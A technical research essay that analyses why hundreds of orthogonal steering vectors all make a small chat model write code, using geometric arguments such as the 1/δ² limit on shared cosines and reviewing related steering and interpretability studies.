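The run of code replies is too long and consistent to be an accident of sampling. The unsteered model would refuse the request, so a reply containing a Python class is easy to attribute to steering. It is much less clear how far the finding extends beyond this model and this kind of request.

Jacob G-W says that the behaviour generalises across different types of prompts, but the replies he prints all answer the same request, and his example search prompt is nearly identical to it. Some of the vectors could therefore depend on details of how the model represents that request. The search would be more convincing if it used several prompts and the final test used others, ideally including non-programming questions, such as ones about cooking or history.

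He judged the replies by reading them, and the model sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a vector that gives code half the time could look like a success or a failure depending on the run. This hardly affects the results for the first few hundred vectors, but it makes it uncertain exactly where the vectors stop working. Ten replies per vector and a program that checks whether each reply parses as code would give a proper success rate.

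Random vectors of norm 20 would be a useful control, since the original unsupervised work used random vectors with the same norms as its learned ones. The alien and science-problem vectors already make it unlikely that every effective steering vector produces code, but they don't show how often a random vector of this norm would.

The vectors are not independent discoveries either, because the search fitted all of them to the same layer-16 average and each one depended on the directions that earlier ones had used. The number 800 therefore describes how many copies of one vector this procedure could make, not how many separate ways to write code the model learned during training.

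### Later work on the unsupervised search

No one appears to have published a repeat of the orthogonal search on a newer model. The closest work, *ARENA4.0 Capstone* (2024), repeats only the first stage. It was a four-day project by two self-described newcomers to the field, and its search produced 128 vectors for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Three of them made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese, but the project reports no coding vector.

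The best norm for Llama was about 0.7, a tenth of the norm of θ₀ in Qwen. The text became less coherent above 0.55 and was mostly nonsense beyond about 0.9. The copies in Qwen were nearly three times as long as the original, and Llama has little room for such an increase. However, the project measured vectors chosen for having a large effect at each norm, and a less direct vector of the same length might reduce coherence less.

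*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) applies the unsupervised search to a larger and newer model, Qwen3-14B. It compares the search with contrastive activation addition and with the paper's own faster method on seven evaluations of AI risk, none about coding. The faster method uses the Jacobian of a later layer's activations instead of the logits. It finds the Jacobian's top right singular vectors, which are the directions of length 1 that cause the largest changes in those activations, in about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. *Power Steering*, a post about the same method, describes it as a linear approximation to the unsupervised search.

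These singular vectors are mutually orthogonal, as the coding vectors are, but in the linear approximation the changes they cause at the later layer are orthogonal too. The method would therefore find vectors with different effects, not many vectors with the same effect. *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), a follow-up to the original unsupervised work, instead fits a shallow network to a stretch of about ten or more layers. This network has the same form as the sum of gates described earlier, and the input directions of its gates can serve as steering vectors. Fitting such a network to layers 9 to 16 of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat would show whether the orthogonal coding vectors open the same gates, though the method may not work on so few layers.

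## Whether one coding direction can explain the orthogonal vectors

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on Jacob G-W's post that a single direction, d, might account for all the coding vectors. Under this hypothesis, each vector from the search is a mixture of d and noise that barely affects the output, and a cosine of about 0.3 with d might be enough to make the model write code. Roger argued that a 2,048-dimensional space has so much room for noise that a search could find a huge number of such vectors, all orthogonal to one another. This would also explain why the copies are longer.

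Here d is best understood as the direction of the gradient of the log-odds of code. If a small step along each coding vector raises the log-odds, the gradient is not zero and its direction can serve as d. The limit in the next few paragraphs holds for any d, including a mean difference.

### How many orthogonal vectors can lean towards d

Another commenter, Kaarel, objected that orthogonal vectors can't all align with d as closely as Roger thought. A vector's length has no effect on its cosine with d, and the squared cosines of orthogonal vectors with d can add up to at most 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) from the earlier example already reach this limit, because their cosines with d = (1, 0) are 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If one of them turned further towards d, the other would have to turn away to stay orthogonal.

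The general proof is short:

1. Scale the m orthogonal vectors to length 1 and call them u₁ to uₘ. The dot product of each with d is now its cosine with d.
2. Add more directions of length 1, orthogonal to these and to one another, until they fill the space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of d's components along all the directions add up to the squared length of d, which is 1.
3. Leave out the added directions. The remaining squares cannot add up to more than 1:

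(u₁ · d)² + … + (uₘ · d)² ≤ 1

If every cosine is at least δ, the left side is at least mδ², so m can be no larger than 1/δ².

| Smallest cosine with d | Largest number of orthogonal vectors |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 400 |
| 0.035 | 816 |

So at most 11 orthogonal vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with d, however many dimensions the space has. In Roger's example, the first vector has a cosine of 0.6, so at most seven others can have a cosine of 0.3. If 800 orthogonal vectors all have the same cosine with d, that cosine can be at most 0.035.

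Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved the same limit in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, while studying inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They also showed that vectors can reach this limit. In three dimensions, the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.577 with the direction (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), and the squares of these cosines add up to 1. The same construction works for 800 vectors in 2,048 dimensions. The limit therefore allows a shared direction, but most of the coding vectors would be almost orthogonal to it.

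### Why the comments give larger figures

The discussion under the post gives a limit of 23 vectors at a cosine of 0.3, not 11. Kaarel had proved a more general result, for vectors whose cosines with one another are at most ε instead of exactly zero:

m ≤ 2(1 − δ²) / (δ² − ε) + 1

With δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, this gives a limit of 23. The proof sums the part of each vector that is orthogonal to d, then squares the result. The square includes each pair of vectors twice, as in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², but Kaarel's expansion appears to count each pair only once. Counting each pair twice removes the 2 from the formula and lowers the limit to 12. Setting ε to zero then gives 1/δ², or 11.

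A reply in the same discussion put the highest cosine that 800 vectors could share at 0.05, which comes from the formula with the extra 2 and with ε set to zero. Without the extra 2, the limit falls to 0.035. Both published figures are correct upper limits, but they are looser than necessary. The exact limit applies here because the search made its vectors orthogonal apart from rounding error.

### What a cosine of 0.035 would imply

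Roger then edited his comment to refer to projections instead of cosines. This keeps the proposal viable, since a longer vector can make up for a small cosine. At norm 20, a cosine of 0.035 gives a component of 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 along d. The rest of the vector would be about 28 times as long as that component. Roger said he did not fully understand how a search could find so much noise with so little effect on the output.

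The calculations below are new and based on that push of 0.7; they are not published results. They assume that only the push along d determines whether the model writes code.

The original vector, θ₀, has a norm of 7, so it would need a cosine of 0.7/7 = 0.1. That is easy to believe because 0.1 is modest, though it is about 4.5 standard deviations above chance. A reply in the comments started from 0.05, arrived at about 0.15 and also found it plausible. No one appears to have measured this cosine, although computing the gradient on a few prompts would be enough.

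A vector of norm 0.7 along d should also produce code, though it would be a tenth as long as θ₀. No one seems to have tried this either, but Jacob G-W's averages are close to a test, since averaging keeps any component that the vectors share. If all 800 vectors had a cosine of 0.035 with d, their plain average would be exactly the vector of norm 0.7 along d. The plain average of 20 vectors should already have had a component of at least 0.7 along d, yet the model refused.

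This failure means that the steering vectors that lead to code do not form a convex region, unless the refusal was an accident of sampling. A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and therefore every average of its points, so if the region were convex, averages of coding vectors would lead to code too. Any rule that requires a minimum push along d gives a convex region, as do many more complicated rules, so the failure counts against all of them. An accident is unlikely, because the averages of two and three vectors also did worse than single vectors.

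The small cosine also implies that about 5% of random vectors of norm 20 should have a large enough component along d to produce code, since a cosine of 0.035 is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero for a random direction in 2,048 dimensions. Roger noticed this problem. It would not arise at a cosine of 0.3, because practically no random vector gets that close to d.

The available evidence is against the 5% figure but is not conclusive. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner report a subjective impression that random vectors don't meaningfully change the model's answer at any norm. They also made a more specific comparison, using random vectors with the same norms as learned ones. Under Roger's proposal, a random vector of norm 7 would need a cosine of at least 0.1 with the coding direction to produce code. This happens about three times in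 a million, so failures at that norm are not evidence against the proposal.

A proper test would use random vectors of norm 20. If 100 of them all failed to produce code, the proposal would be very hard to defend, since the chance of that happening would be less than 1% if 5% of such vectors produced code.

### A shared direction in image classifiers

One direction can explain a similar result in image recognition. Tramèr and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each image, they computed the gradient of the network's error and built orthogonal perturbations with equal components along this gradient, each with a norm of at most 5. On average, 44 perturbations per image made the network misread the digit, and for the most vulnerable images more than 200 did. Random mixtures of the perturbations, with norm 5, caused misreadings 99% of the time.

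These numbers are much easier to reach than 800. By the same limit, 44 orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.15 with the gradient, about four times the cosine that 800 can each have.

Tramèr and colleagues also had to deliberately divide the gradient among their orthogonal perturbations. Another of their methods found the best perturbation first, then searched for the best one orthogonal to it. This method found only one perturbation per image, because the best perturbation lay almost exactly along the gradient and no perturbation orthogonal to it worked.

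Jacob G-W's search also finds vectors one at a time, and no rule reserves part of d for later ones. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 would use up as much of d as some 70 vectors at 0.035. As d ran out, later vectors would need to be longer to push equally far along it. Instead, the norms stayed high for about 700 vectors and then fell. The search may have spread d evenly across the vectors because it ran for only a limited number of steps on each, but the one-direction proposal gives no reason to expect this.

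This is easy to check because Jacob G-W published the vectors. One would compute the gradient direction and sum its squared cosines with the 800 vectors. If each vector needs a cosine of 0.035, the total should be close to 1. A random direction would give about 800/2,048, or 0.39. A total near 0.39 would mean that a typical coding vector is no more aligned with d than a random vector is.

### How separate pushes combine

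The averages also contain information about how the later layers combine several pushes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this for pairs of directions. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a direction and recorded the angle at which the activation near the end of the model had changed by a set amount. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted the formula

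response = F(w₁|f₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · v|ᵖ)

Here v is the perturbation, f₁ and f₂ are the two directions, and the weights w₁ and w₂ describe the model's sensitivity to each. The function F turns the sum into a response. If p is 2 and the weights are equal, an even mixture has the same effect as either direction alone at the same length. A larger p makes the mixture less effective, and when p is very large, only the larger component affects the response.

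The tested directions included mean differences for 33 concepts, nine of them programming languages. The median p was 2.30 for the mean differences, 2.16 for vectors from an unsupervised search like Mack and Turner's, and 2.02 for random directions. So the model is slightly more sensitive to directions with a meaning than to mixtures of them. The difference is small because, at p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% longer than either direction alone to have the same effect.

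This kind of sensitivity explains only a small part of why Roger's noise was harmless. If the formula held for many directions at once, noise spread evenly over 800 of them would have the same effect as a push along a single direction once the noise was about 1.5 times as long as the push. In the one-direction proposal, the noise is 28 times as long.

The formula is more helpful for the averages. A rough comparison treats 20 coding vectors as 20 directions to which the model is equally sensitive. The table gives the effective size of their average under several rules, on a scale where a single coding vector of norm 20 has size 1.

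| Rule | Plain average | Average rescaled to norm 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes add along one shared direction | 1.00 | 4.47 |
| p = 2 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| p = 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Only the largest component counts | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Model's reply | refusal | code |

A single coding vector shortened to norm 7 has size 0.35 and fails. The plain average of two vectors has size 0.71 at p = 2 and works only some of the time, so the size needed to produce code is probably around 0.7. With p close to 2, both replies in the table fall on the correct side of that threshold. The plain average would succeed if the vectors acted through a shared direction, and the rescaled average would fail if only the largest component counted. If this explanation is right, a single coding vector shortened to norm 14 should also work only some of the time.

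But the formula cannot be the whole explanation, because it describes how far an activation moves, not in which direction. It also predicts the same effect for a vector and its reverse, and it would be surprising if subtracting a coding vector made the model write code.

### Several copies of the coding feature

Jacob G-W suggested that the model may have more than one feature for coding. Since a model's features probably overlap, several orthogonal coding features would let it use whichever one interfered least with the rest of the text. This would be most useful for common features, which have to combine with many others. A commenter added that early in training, a model may not yet represent different examples of code as the same kind of thing, and may learn a separate representation for each.

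Jacob G-W himself doubted that this would require 800 features. The search also found roughly 800 vectors for speaking as an alien species, which is presumably much rarer in the training data than code. Copies of a feature should also work at about the same norm as the original, but the shortened vectors had no effect.

All the vectors produce code, but that cannot settle whether one coding direction can explain them. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude from their experiments that a vector's effect on behaviour does not show that it represents a particular concept. Jacob G-W proposed a better test, which is to let the model write code without steering and check whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's method could provide a second test, since two genuine features should give a p above 2. They warn that some directions with a high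 p do not behave like features, so a value near 2 would be more informative than a high one.

### Unnatural activations

The coding vectors may instead push activations outside the range that occurs in normal text, much as adversarial examples exploit an image classifier. The vectors' length supports this idea, and gradient descent is good at finding such perturbations.

Jacob G-W had two arguments against this explanation. The first was that the KL divergence plots looked different for different behaviours, whereas a search that merely exploited the network should do about equally well for all of them. This argument became much weaker when the counts of working vectors turned out to be similar across behaviours. The second was that the vectors work on several types of prompts, but adversarial perturbations can be general too. Tramèr and colleagues found 44 perturbations for an average image,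 and about 25 of them also fooled a second network.

A bigger weakness is that unnatural activations could just as easily lead to nonsense. The model mostly produced recognisable Python classes, so something in the later layers must turn the strange activations into normal output. Checking for the vectors in the model's activations on ordinary code would help here too. If they are absent, the model does not normally use them to write code, but we would still need to explain why steering with them works.

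### One vector per code token

Another commenter proposed that each vector might represent a single token common in code, such as "class" or "def". Steering with that vector would make the model likely to produce the token soon, and once the token appeared, the model would continue in code. A vocabulary could plausibly contain 800 such tokens. A mixture of many token vectors need not represent any token, which would explain why the plain averages failed.

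The rescaled averages are evidence against the idea that each vector favours a different token, since they mix the same vectors and still produced code. The KL divergences also show that, for roughly the first 700 vectors, the next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt were very close to those under θ₀, so the vectors did not each favour a different token at that point. They might still do so later in the reply, but the search fitted every vector to the same layer-16 average, so nothing in the search pushed them towards different tokens.

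### Many inputs and one later state

The remaining explanation is that layers 9 to 16 turn many different inputs into nearly the same state. One commenter tested this on the prompt "How do I feed the cat?" by adding each coding vector at layer 8 and comparing the resulting activations at layer 16 with those produced by one of the coding vectors. The cosine similarities were high for most of the vectors and lower for the last ones, which also produce code less reliably. With random steering vectors, the similarities at layer 16 were quite low.

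This shows that the match also holds for a prompt about feeding a cat. The high cosines are expected, because the search optimised the vectors to produce similar layer-16 states. The random control shows that steering at layer 8 does not always lead to similar states, but the comparison is fair only if the random vectors had the same norms as the coding vectors.

A linear map can send orthogonal inputs to parallel outputs, though the commenter attributed the result to the network being nonlinear. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y, 0) sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). The output depends only on the input's component along the diagonal, which is the same for both inputs.

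The same is true of any linear map that sends all 800 vectors to one nonzero output. The vectors can differ only in directions that the map sends to zero, so they must all share the same component orthogonal to those directions, and its norm can be at most 20/√800 ≈ 0.7. A linear version of this explanation is therefore Roger's proposal again, and it fails for the same reason. A linear map would send the average of the vectors to the same output as each vector.

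Independent evidence indicates that real networks merge different inputs nonlinearly. The 2024 paper *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* gradually moved activations after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's.

The output barely changed within what the 2024 paper calls stable regions, but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Moving between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of gates in the network switched on or off.

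In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that layers funnel activations into attracting basins, regions where nearby activations end up relatively close together. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, compliant replies and refusals lay in different basins. Moving only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

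They also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. When steering from English to Chinese, they set the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the most stable point of the next basin. On general web text, 77.9% of tokens were then Chinese, compared with 74.8% using the best fixed strength. The gain is small, but it suggests that the basins affect what the model writes.

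If code has a basin too, the results for shortened and averaged vectors make more sense. A vector would have to be long enough to move the activation out of its original basin, and a plain average might be too short. Once the activation reached the code basin, the later layers would reduce the remaining differences between the vectors.

However, Finlayson and colleagues did not test coding vectors, and the basin would need an unusual shape, extending around the starting activation in hundreds of directions. If it were a compact region off to one side, all the vectors leading into it would point partly towards its centre, and the limit of 1/δ² would apply again. Basins also do not explain why three different behaviours each gave roughly 800 vectors.

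A researcher could test whether the layers act nonlinearly without reading the model's replies. The researcher would record the change that each of 20 coding vectors causes at layer 16 and average the 20 changes. They would then steer with the average of the 20 vectors and record the change it causes at the same layer. In a linear network, the two results would be identical. Repeating the comparison at every layer from 9 to 16 would show where they begin to differ.

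## Tests of whether differently directed vectors have the same effect

The experiments in this section steer politeness, mathematical reasoning and other behaviours, but not coding, so they can't show how many coding vectors a model has. In the coding search, researchers fitted every vector to one target. These experiments test whether vectors that point in different directions also have the same effect when researchers make them separately. If so, the orthogonal coding vectors are less unusual.

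### The claim that behaviour cannot single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that a vector pointing in a different direction can give the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. Their proof adds a vector from the null space to a steering vector, which changes its direction but not its first-order effect. Any multiple of the added vector also works, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect.

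The proof needs only one direction in the null space, so it doesn't show how far apart two equivalent vectors can be in practice. The paper tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer towards five traits: formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each vector v was the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts, and classifiers scored the outputs for the trait from 0 to 1.

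They compared vectors by Cohen's d (unrelated to the target direction d), an effect size equal to the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They treated two vectors as equivalent if the absolute value of this effect size was below 0.2.

The first test compared v alone with the sum of v and a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, on 100 prompts. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average effect size was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. In a repeat with 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Three of the ten combinations of model and trait exceeded the threshold: sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama.

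### A small change to a vector of unknown length

Adding a vector of length 1 is a large change if v is short and a tiny one if v is long:

| Norm of v | Angle between v and the changed vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 5 | 11° | 0.98 |
| 20 | 3° | 0.999 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the norm of v. If the norm was 5 or more, they compared v with a near copy of itself, and the result is almost no evidence about vectors that point in other directions. They also varied the steering strength from 0 to 3, but this doesn't help, because the strength multiplies both parts of the sum and doesn't change the angle.

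The test is also rather noisy. With 100 outputs for each vector, two vectors with the same effect would still appear to differ by an effect size of about 0.11 on average, if their scores varied independently. The reported averages are close to that, so they show no clear difference, but the test would have missed a modest one.

A further test used prompts on other topics and in other genres. In it, the effect sizes for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the original kind of prompt, far above the threshold. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the high variance of the classifiers' scores for these traits. But the effect size is a difference divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance alone should make it smaller. I take 0.7 as a sign that the added vector sometimes had an effect.

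### Opposed vectors with similar scores

The cosine between the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations for the same prompts ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the effect size never exceeded 0.26 and was below 0.2 in eight of the ten cases. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the effect size 0.19.

Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 can have the same effect. If the gradient direction for the trait lies halfway between them, each has a cosine of 0.48 with it. But a principal component has no natural sign, so a program can return either the vector or its negative. If it had returned the negative, the cosine would have been +0.54 and a small push along the vector would have had the opposite effect. It is very unlikely that the arbitrary sign would match the mean difference each time by chance.

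A simpler explanation is that some of these vectors have very little effect. Two vectors that don't change a text's sentiment will get the same score, whatever their directions. Ruling this out requires the score without steering, which Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report for this comparison. If both vectors had raised the score from, say, 0.3 to 0.8, the result would have been strong evidence for their claim.

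The coding vectors do better on this point, since the unsteered model would normally have refused the printed request.

### Logit distances and Pythagoras' theorem

The last test compared logits directly. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the logits moved when they added an orthogonal vector to v. They divided this by the distance between the logits under v and the logits under a random vector of the same length as v, applied alone. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. They conclude that orthogonal changes disturb the output less than random directions do.

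Geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71. Random vectors in a large space are nearly orthogonal to everything, so suppose that v = (5, 0, 0), the orthogonal vector is (0, 5, 0) and the random vector is (0, 0, 5). Adding the orthogonal vector to v gives (5, 5, 0), which is a distance of 5 from v. The distance from v to the random vector is √(5² + 5²) = 7.07, because getting there means removing v as well as adding something new. The ratio is 5/7.07 = 0.71. A linear map that stretched every direction equally would keep this ratio, even though it has no null space.

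More generally, if a vector's effects on the logits add up and unrelated vectors have unrelated effects, the third distance should follow from the other two by Pythagoras' theorem. It does, to within 15%:

| Model and trait | Shift caused by v | Further shift from the orthogonal vector | Distance between v and random vector | The same distance by Pythagoras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
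| Qwen, sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 86.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 73.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 96.9 | 99.5 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 100.9 | 107.3 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 239.1 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 | 153.0 |
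| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 147.0 |

In the first two columns of figures, which are the informative ones, the orthogonal vector moved Qwen's logits 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as v did, so the model was about as sensitive to a random direction as to the steering vector. In Llama the range was 0.54 to 0.84, so it is less sensitive to random directions than to v. That would help a partly aligned vector, but random directions still have a substantial effect.

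These figures are hard to reconcile with a huge null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer its size from how activations vary, not from the Jacobian. At the middle layer, a random vector's component along the directions they counted has about a quarter of the vector's length in Qwen (√(127/2,048) = 0.25) and about an eighth in Llama. If only those directions had an effect, the random vectors should have moved the logits far less than they did.

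Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged but still adds to the distance. KL divergence would avoid this problem.

The tests also didn't directly check whether a large change of direction leaves the behaviour unchanged. The test that scored traits added vectors of length 1, and the test that added vectors as long as v measured only logits. Scoring traits with the longer vectors would have tested this directly. The paper's general claim may well be right, since a trait score reduces a whole text to one number and many different vectors could produce the same score. The orthogonal coding vectors are a better example of this than anything in the paper.

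### Similar vectors that fail and dissimilar ones that work

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. They used steering to try to make the models mention the cue in their written reasoning. They also report the success rate without steering, so readers can tell whether a vector had an effect. They scaled all vectors to length 1 and used a strength of 5 for the main results, so differences in length can't explain differences in effect.

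In Qwen-3.5 9B, three vectors built separately from BBH, MMLU and GPQA questions, and a fourth built from all three sets, had pairwise cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance for random directions. But the vectors hardly worked. The model mentioned the cue about as often as before on BBH and MMLU, and in 5 percentage points more of the answers on GPQA, which could easily be chance with 136 questions. What the vectors had in common therefore did not make the model mention the cue. Vectors built by the same method may be similar because of an artifact of that method.

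In Gemma-3 12B, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues compared mean-difference vectors with vectors they had trained by gradient descent. The two kinds were almost exactly orthogonal, with cosines within 0.04 of zero, and they describe the effects as comparable. However, they measured these cosines for GPQA, where the mean difference raised the rate by 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. As with the principal components, both vectors may have had no effect.

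On MMLU, the mean-difference vector raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue from 62% to 89%, and all four ways of building a vector gave gains of 24 to 28 points. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the cosines between those four vectors, which would take only a few dot products to compute. If the vectors from gradient descent are orthogonal to the mean difference on MMLU too, this would be the clearest case outside coding of separately made orthogonal vectors with the same effect.

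Equal averages can also hide different effects. With one cue on GPQA, steering Gemma-3 12B made 15% of the answers start mentioning the cue and another 15% stop, so the net change was about zero. Similarly, two vectors could both gain 25 points by changing different answers. Comparing them answer by answer would be a stricter test. It would also show whether coding vectors that all produce code do so on the same prompts.

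### Vectors at different layers

Some of these cosines compare vectors from different layers. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector built from BBH comes from layer 3 and the one built from MMLU comes from layer 10. Their cosine is 0.04, yet the BBH vector also worked on MMLU. Nguyen and colleagues consider such comparisons legitimate because every layer adds to the same residual stream. But the added vector also changes what the layers in between compute, so its effect may have a different direction by layer 10.

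In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a steering vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each in a separate run. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Without steering, the model's average score on six benchmarks was 14.3%. Most of the vectors raised it to between 35% and 40%, but the one at the last layer raised it to only 29.4% and two others to about 21%.

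They then measured how each vector changed the activations at later layers. The change caused by the layer-10 vector had a cosine of 0.51 with the vector trained at layer 11, but only 0.09 with the one trained at layer 19. Both the layer-10 and layer-19 vectors improved the model's answers, so the layer-10 vector did not need to turn into the layer-19 vector to produce a similar gain.

At the end of the network, however, the vectors at every layer except the last had similar effects. The average changes they made to the final activation had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The average change made by the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest.

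This finding is relevant to the idea that later layers turn many different inputs into nearly the same state. The coding search trained its vectors to agree at layer 16, but Sinii and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and still found agreement. However, only the average changes agreed, and the changes to single tokens varied considerably. It is also unclear how much of the agreement would result from adding any random vector at an early layer.

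Sinii and colleagues also ran a test that more closely resembles the coding search. At layers 14 and 15, they trained two more vectors, each orthogonal to the earlier ones at that layer. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, whereas hundreds of orthogonal coding vectors kept working.

The scoring may explain part of the difference. A reply is scored only as code or not code, so a somewhat weaker coding vector can still pass, whereas a weaker reasoning vector gets a lower score. Training for reward may also find the best direction first, leaving weaker ones for later vectors, as the one-at-a-time search did in the digit classifiers. Two extra vectors are too few to show where the decline would stop, but the result gives reason not to assume that many orthogonal vectors can produce any given behaviour.

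### Agreement among the examples

Before steering with a mean-difference vector, researchers can judge whether it is likely to work. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of examples for each, and computed the cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the average difference for that behaviour. For behaviours with higher cosines, steering had larger effects on new prompts and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer of them.

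Part of this may be due to the length of the steering vectors. If two examples have differences (3, 4) and (3, −4), their average is (3, 0), which has length 3. If both differences are (5, 0), the average has length 5. All four differences have length 5, but the pair that agrees gives a longer average, which changes the activations more at the same α. Scaling the averaged vectors to the same length would show whether agreement has a separate effect.

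Braun also found that steering worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Nguyen and colleagues found no such link on GPQA, where steering did not work better when a probe could better detect that the model would mention the cue. Braun's result deserves more weight because it covers 36 behaviours, while Nguyen and colleagues had only four cues for each model and their probes fitted the training data perfectly but did only a little better than chance on new GPQA questions. However, Braun tested one fairly old model on questions with two possible answers.

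His comparison of training prompts is more relevant to the coding vectors. He built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. The vectors for a behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be easy with the others. At least some of the vectors must have had an effect to produce that pattern, so this is better evidence than the comparison with principal components that different directions can have similar effects. Here too, though, vectors with similar average scores may affect individual prompts differently.

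### Three cosines that are easily confused

These studies use "cosine similarity" for different comparisons, and a value such as 0.3 means something different in each:

| Cosine between | What it measures | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| two steering vectors | whether they point the same way | little about the effect of either |
| a steering vector and single examples | how far the examples agree | how reliably a mean-difference vector steers |
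| a steering vector and the gradient direction | how directly it pushes towards the behaviour | the effect of a small push, given the norm of the vector and the length of the gradient |

If the gradient of the log-odds points along (1, 0), the steering vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same first-order effect on the log-odds, because both have a component of 3 along the gradient. Their cosine similarity is only −0.28. The vectors (0, 5) and (1, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but only the second has a first-order effect.

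The second pair matters for coding. Under the one-direction proposal, the original coding vector needed a cosine of only about 0.1 with the gradient direction. A vector with a cosine of 0.98 with the original could have any cosine from −0.10 to 0.30 with the gradient direction. It could therefore be three times as effective as the original or steer the model away from code, though a random change of that size would rarely alter the effect so much.

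A low cosine with single examples is much less of a problem. Suppose that each example's difference has a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction of a behaviour, that all the differences have the same length, and that the rest of each is independent noise. Averaging 50 of them cancels most of the noise and gives a vector with a cosine of 0.91 with the true direction. Two such vectors from separate sets of 50 examples would have a cosine of about 0.83 with each other. Braun similarly found that, for most behaviours, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, although the overlap between the two samples raises this figure slightly.

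Only a vector's cosine with the gradient direction predicts its effect from the way the model computes its output. None of these studies measured this cosine for whole behaviours, but Sinii and colleagues measured something close to it for last-layer vectors. No layers follow these vectors, so, apart from the final rescaling, the gradient of a token's logit is the vector that the model stores for that token. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the steering vector's highest cosine with a token's stored vector was 0.37, for the token "To".

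The steering vector's main visible effect was to make answers begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt without steering gave about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy, even though a component orthogonal to the "To" token's vector made up 93% of the steering vector's length. So a steering vector can work largely through one direction even when its cosine with that direction is only near 0.3, at least when no later layers can alter its effect.

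In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the highest cosines were only 0.12 for "final" and 0.11 for "Step". Steering mainly raised the probability of "Step" at the start of the answer, even though "final" had a slightly higher cosine. The tokens' probabilities before steering may explain this.

The gradient at the unsteered activation may be a poor guide to the effect of a coding vector of norm 20. The total change in the log-odds of code exactly equals the dot product of the added vector, αv, with the average of the gradients at every strength from zero to α. One can approximate that average by computing the gradient at perhaps 20 evenly spaced strengths. For two orthogonal coding vectors, the cosine between their average gradients would show whether the model responds to both along the same direction.
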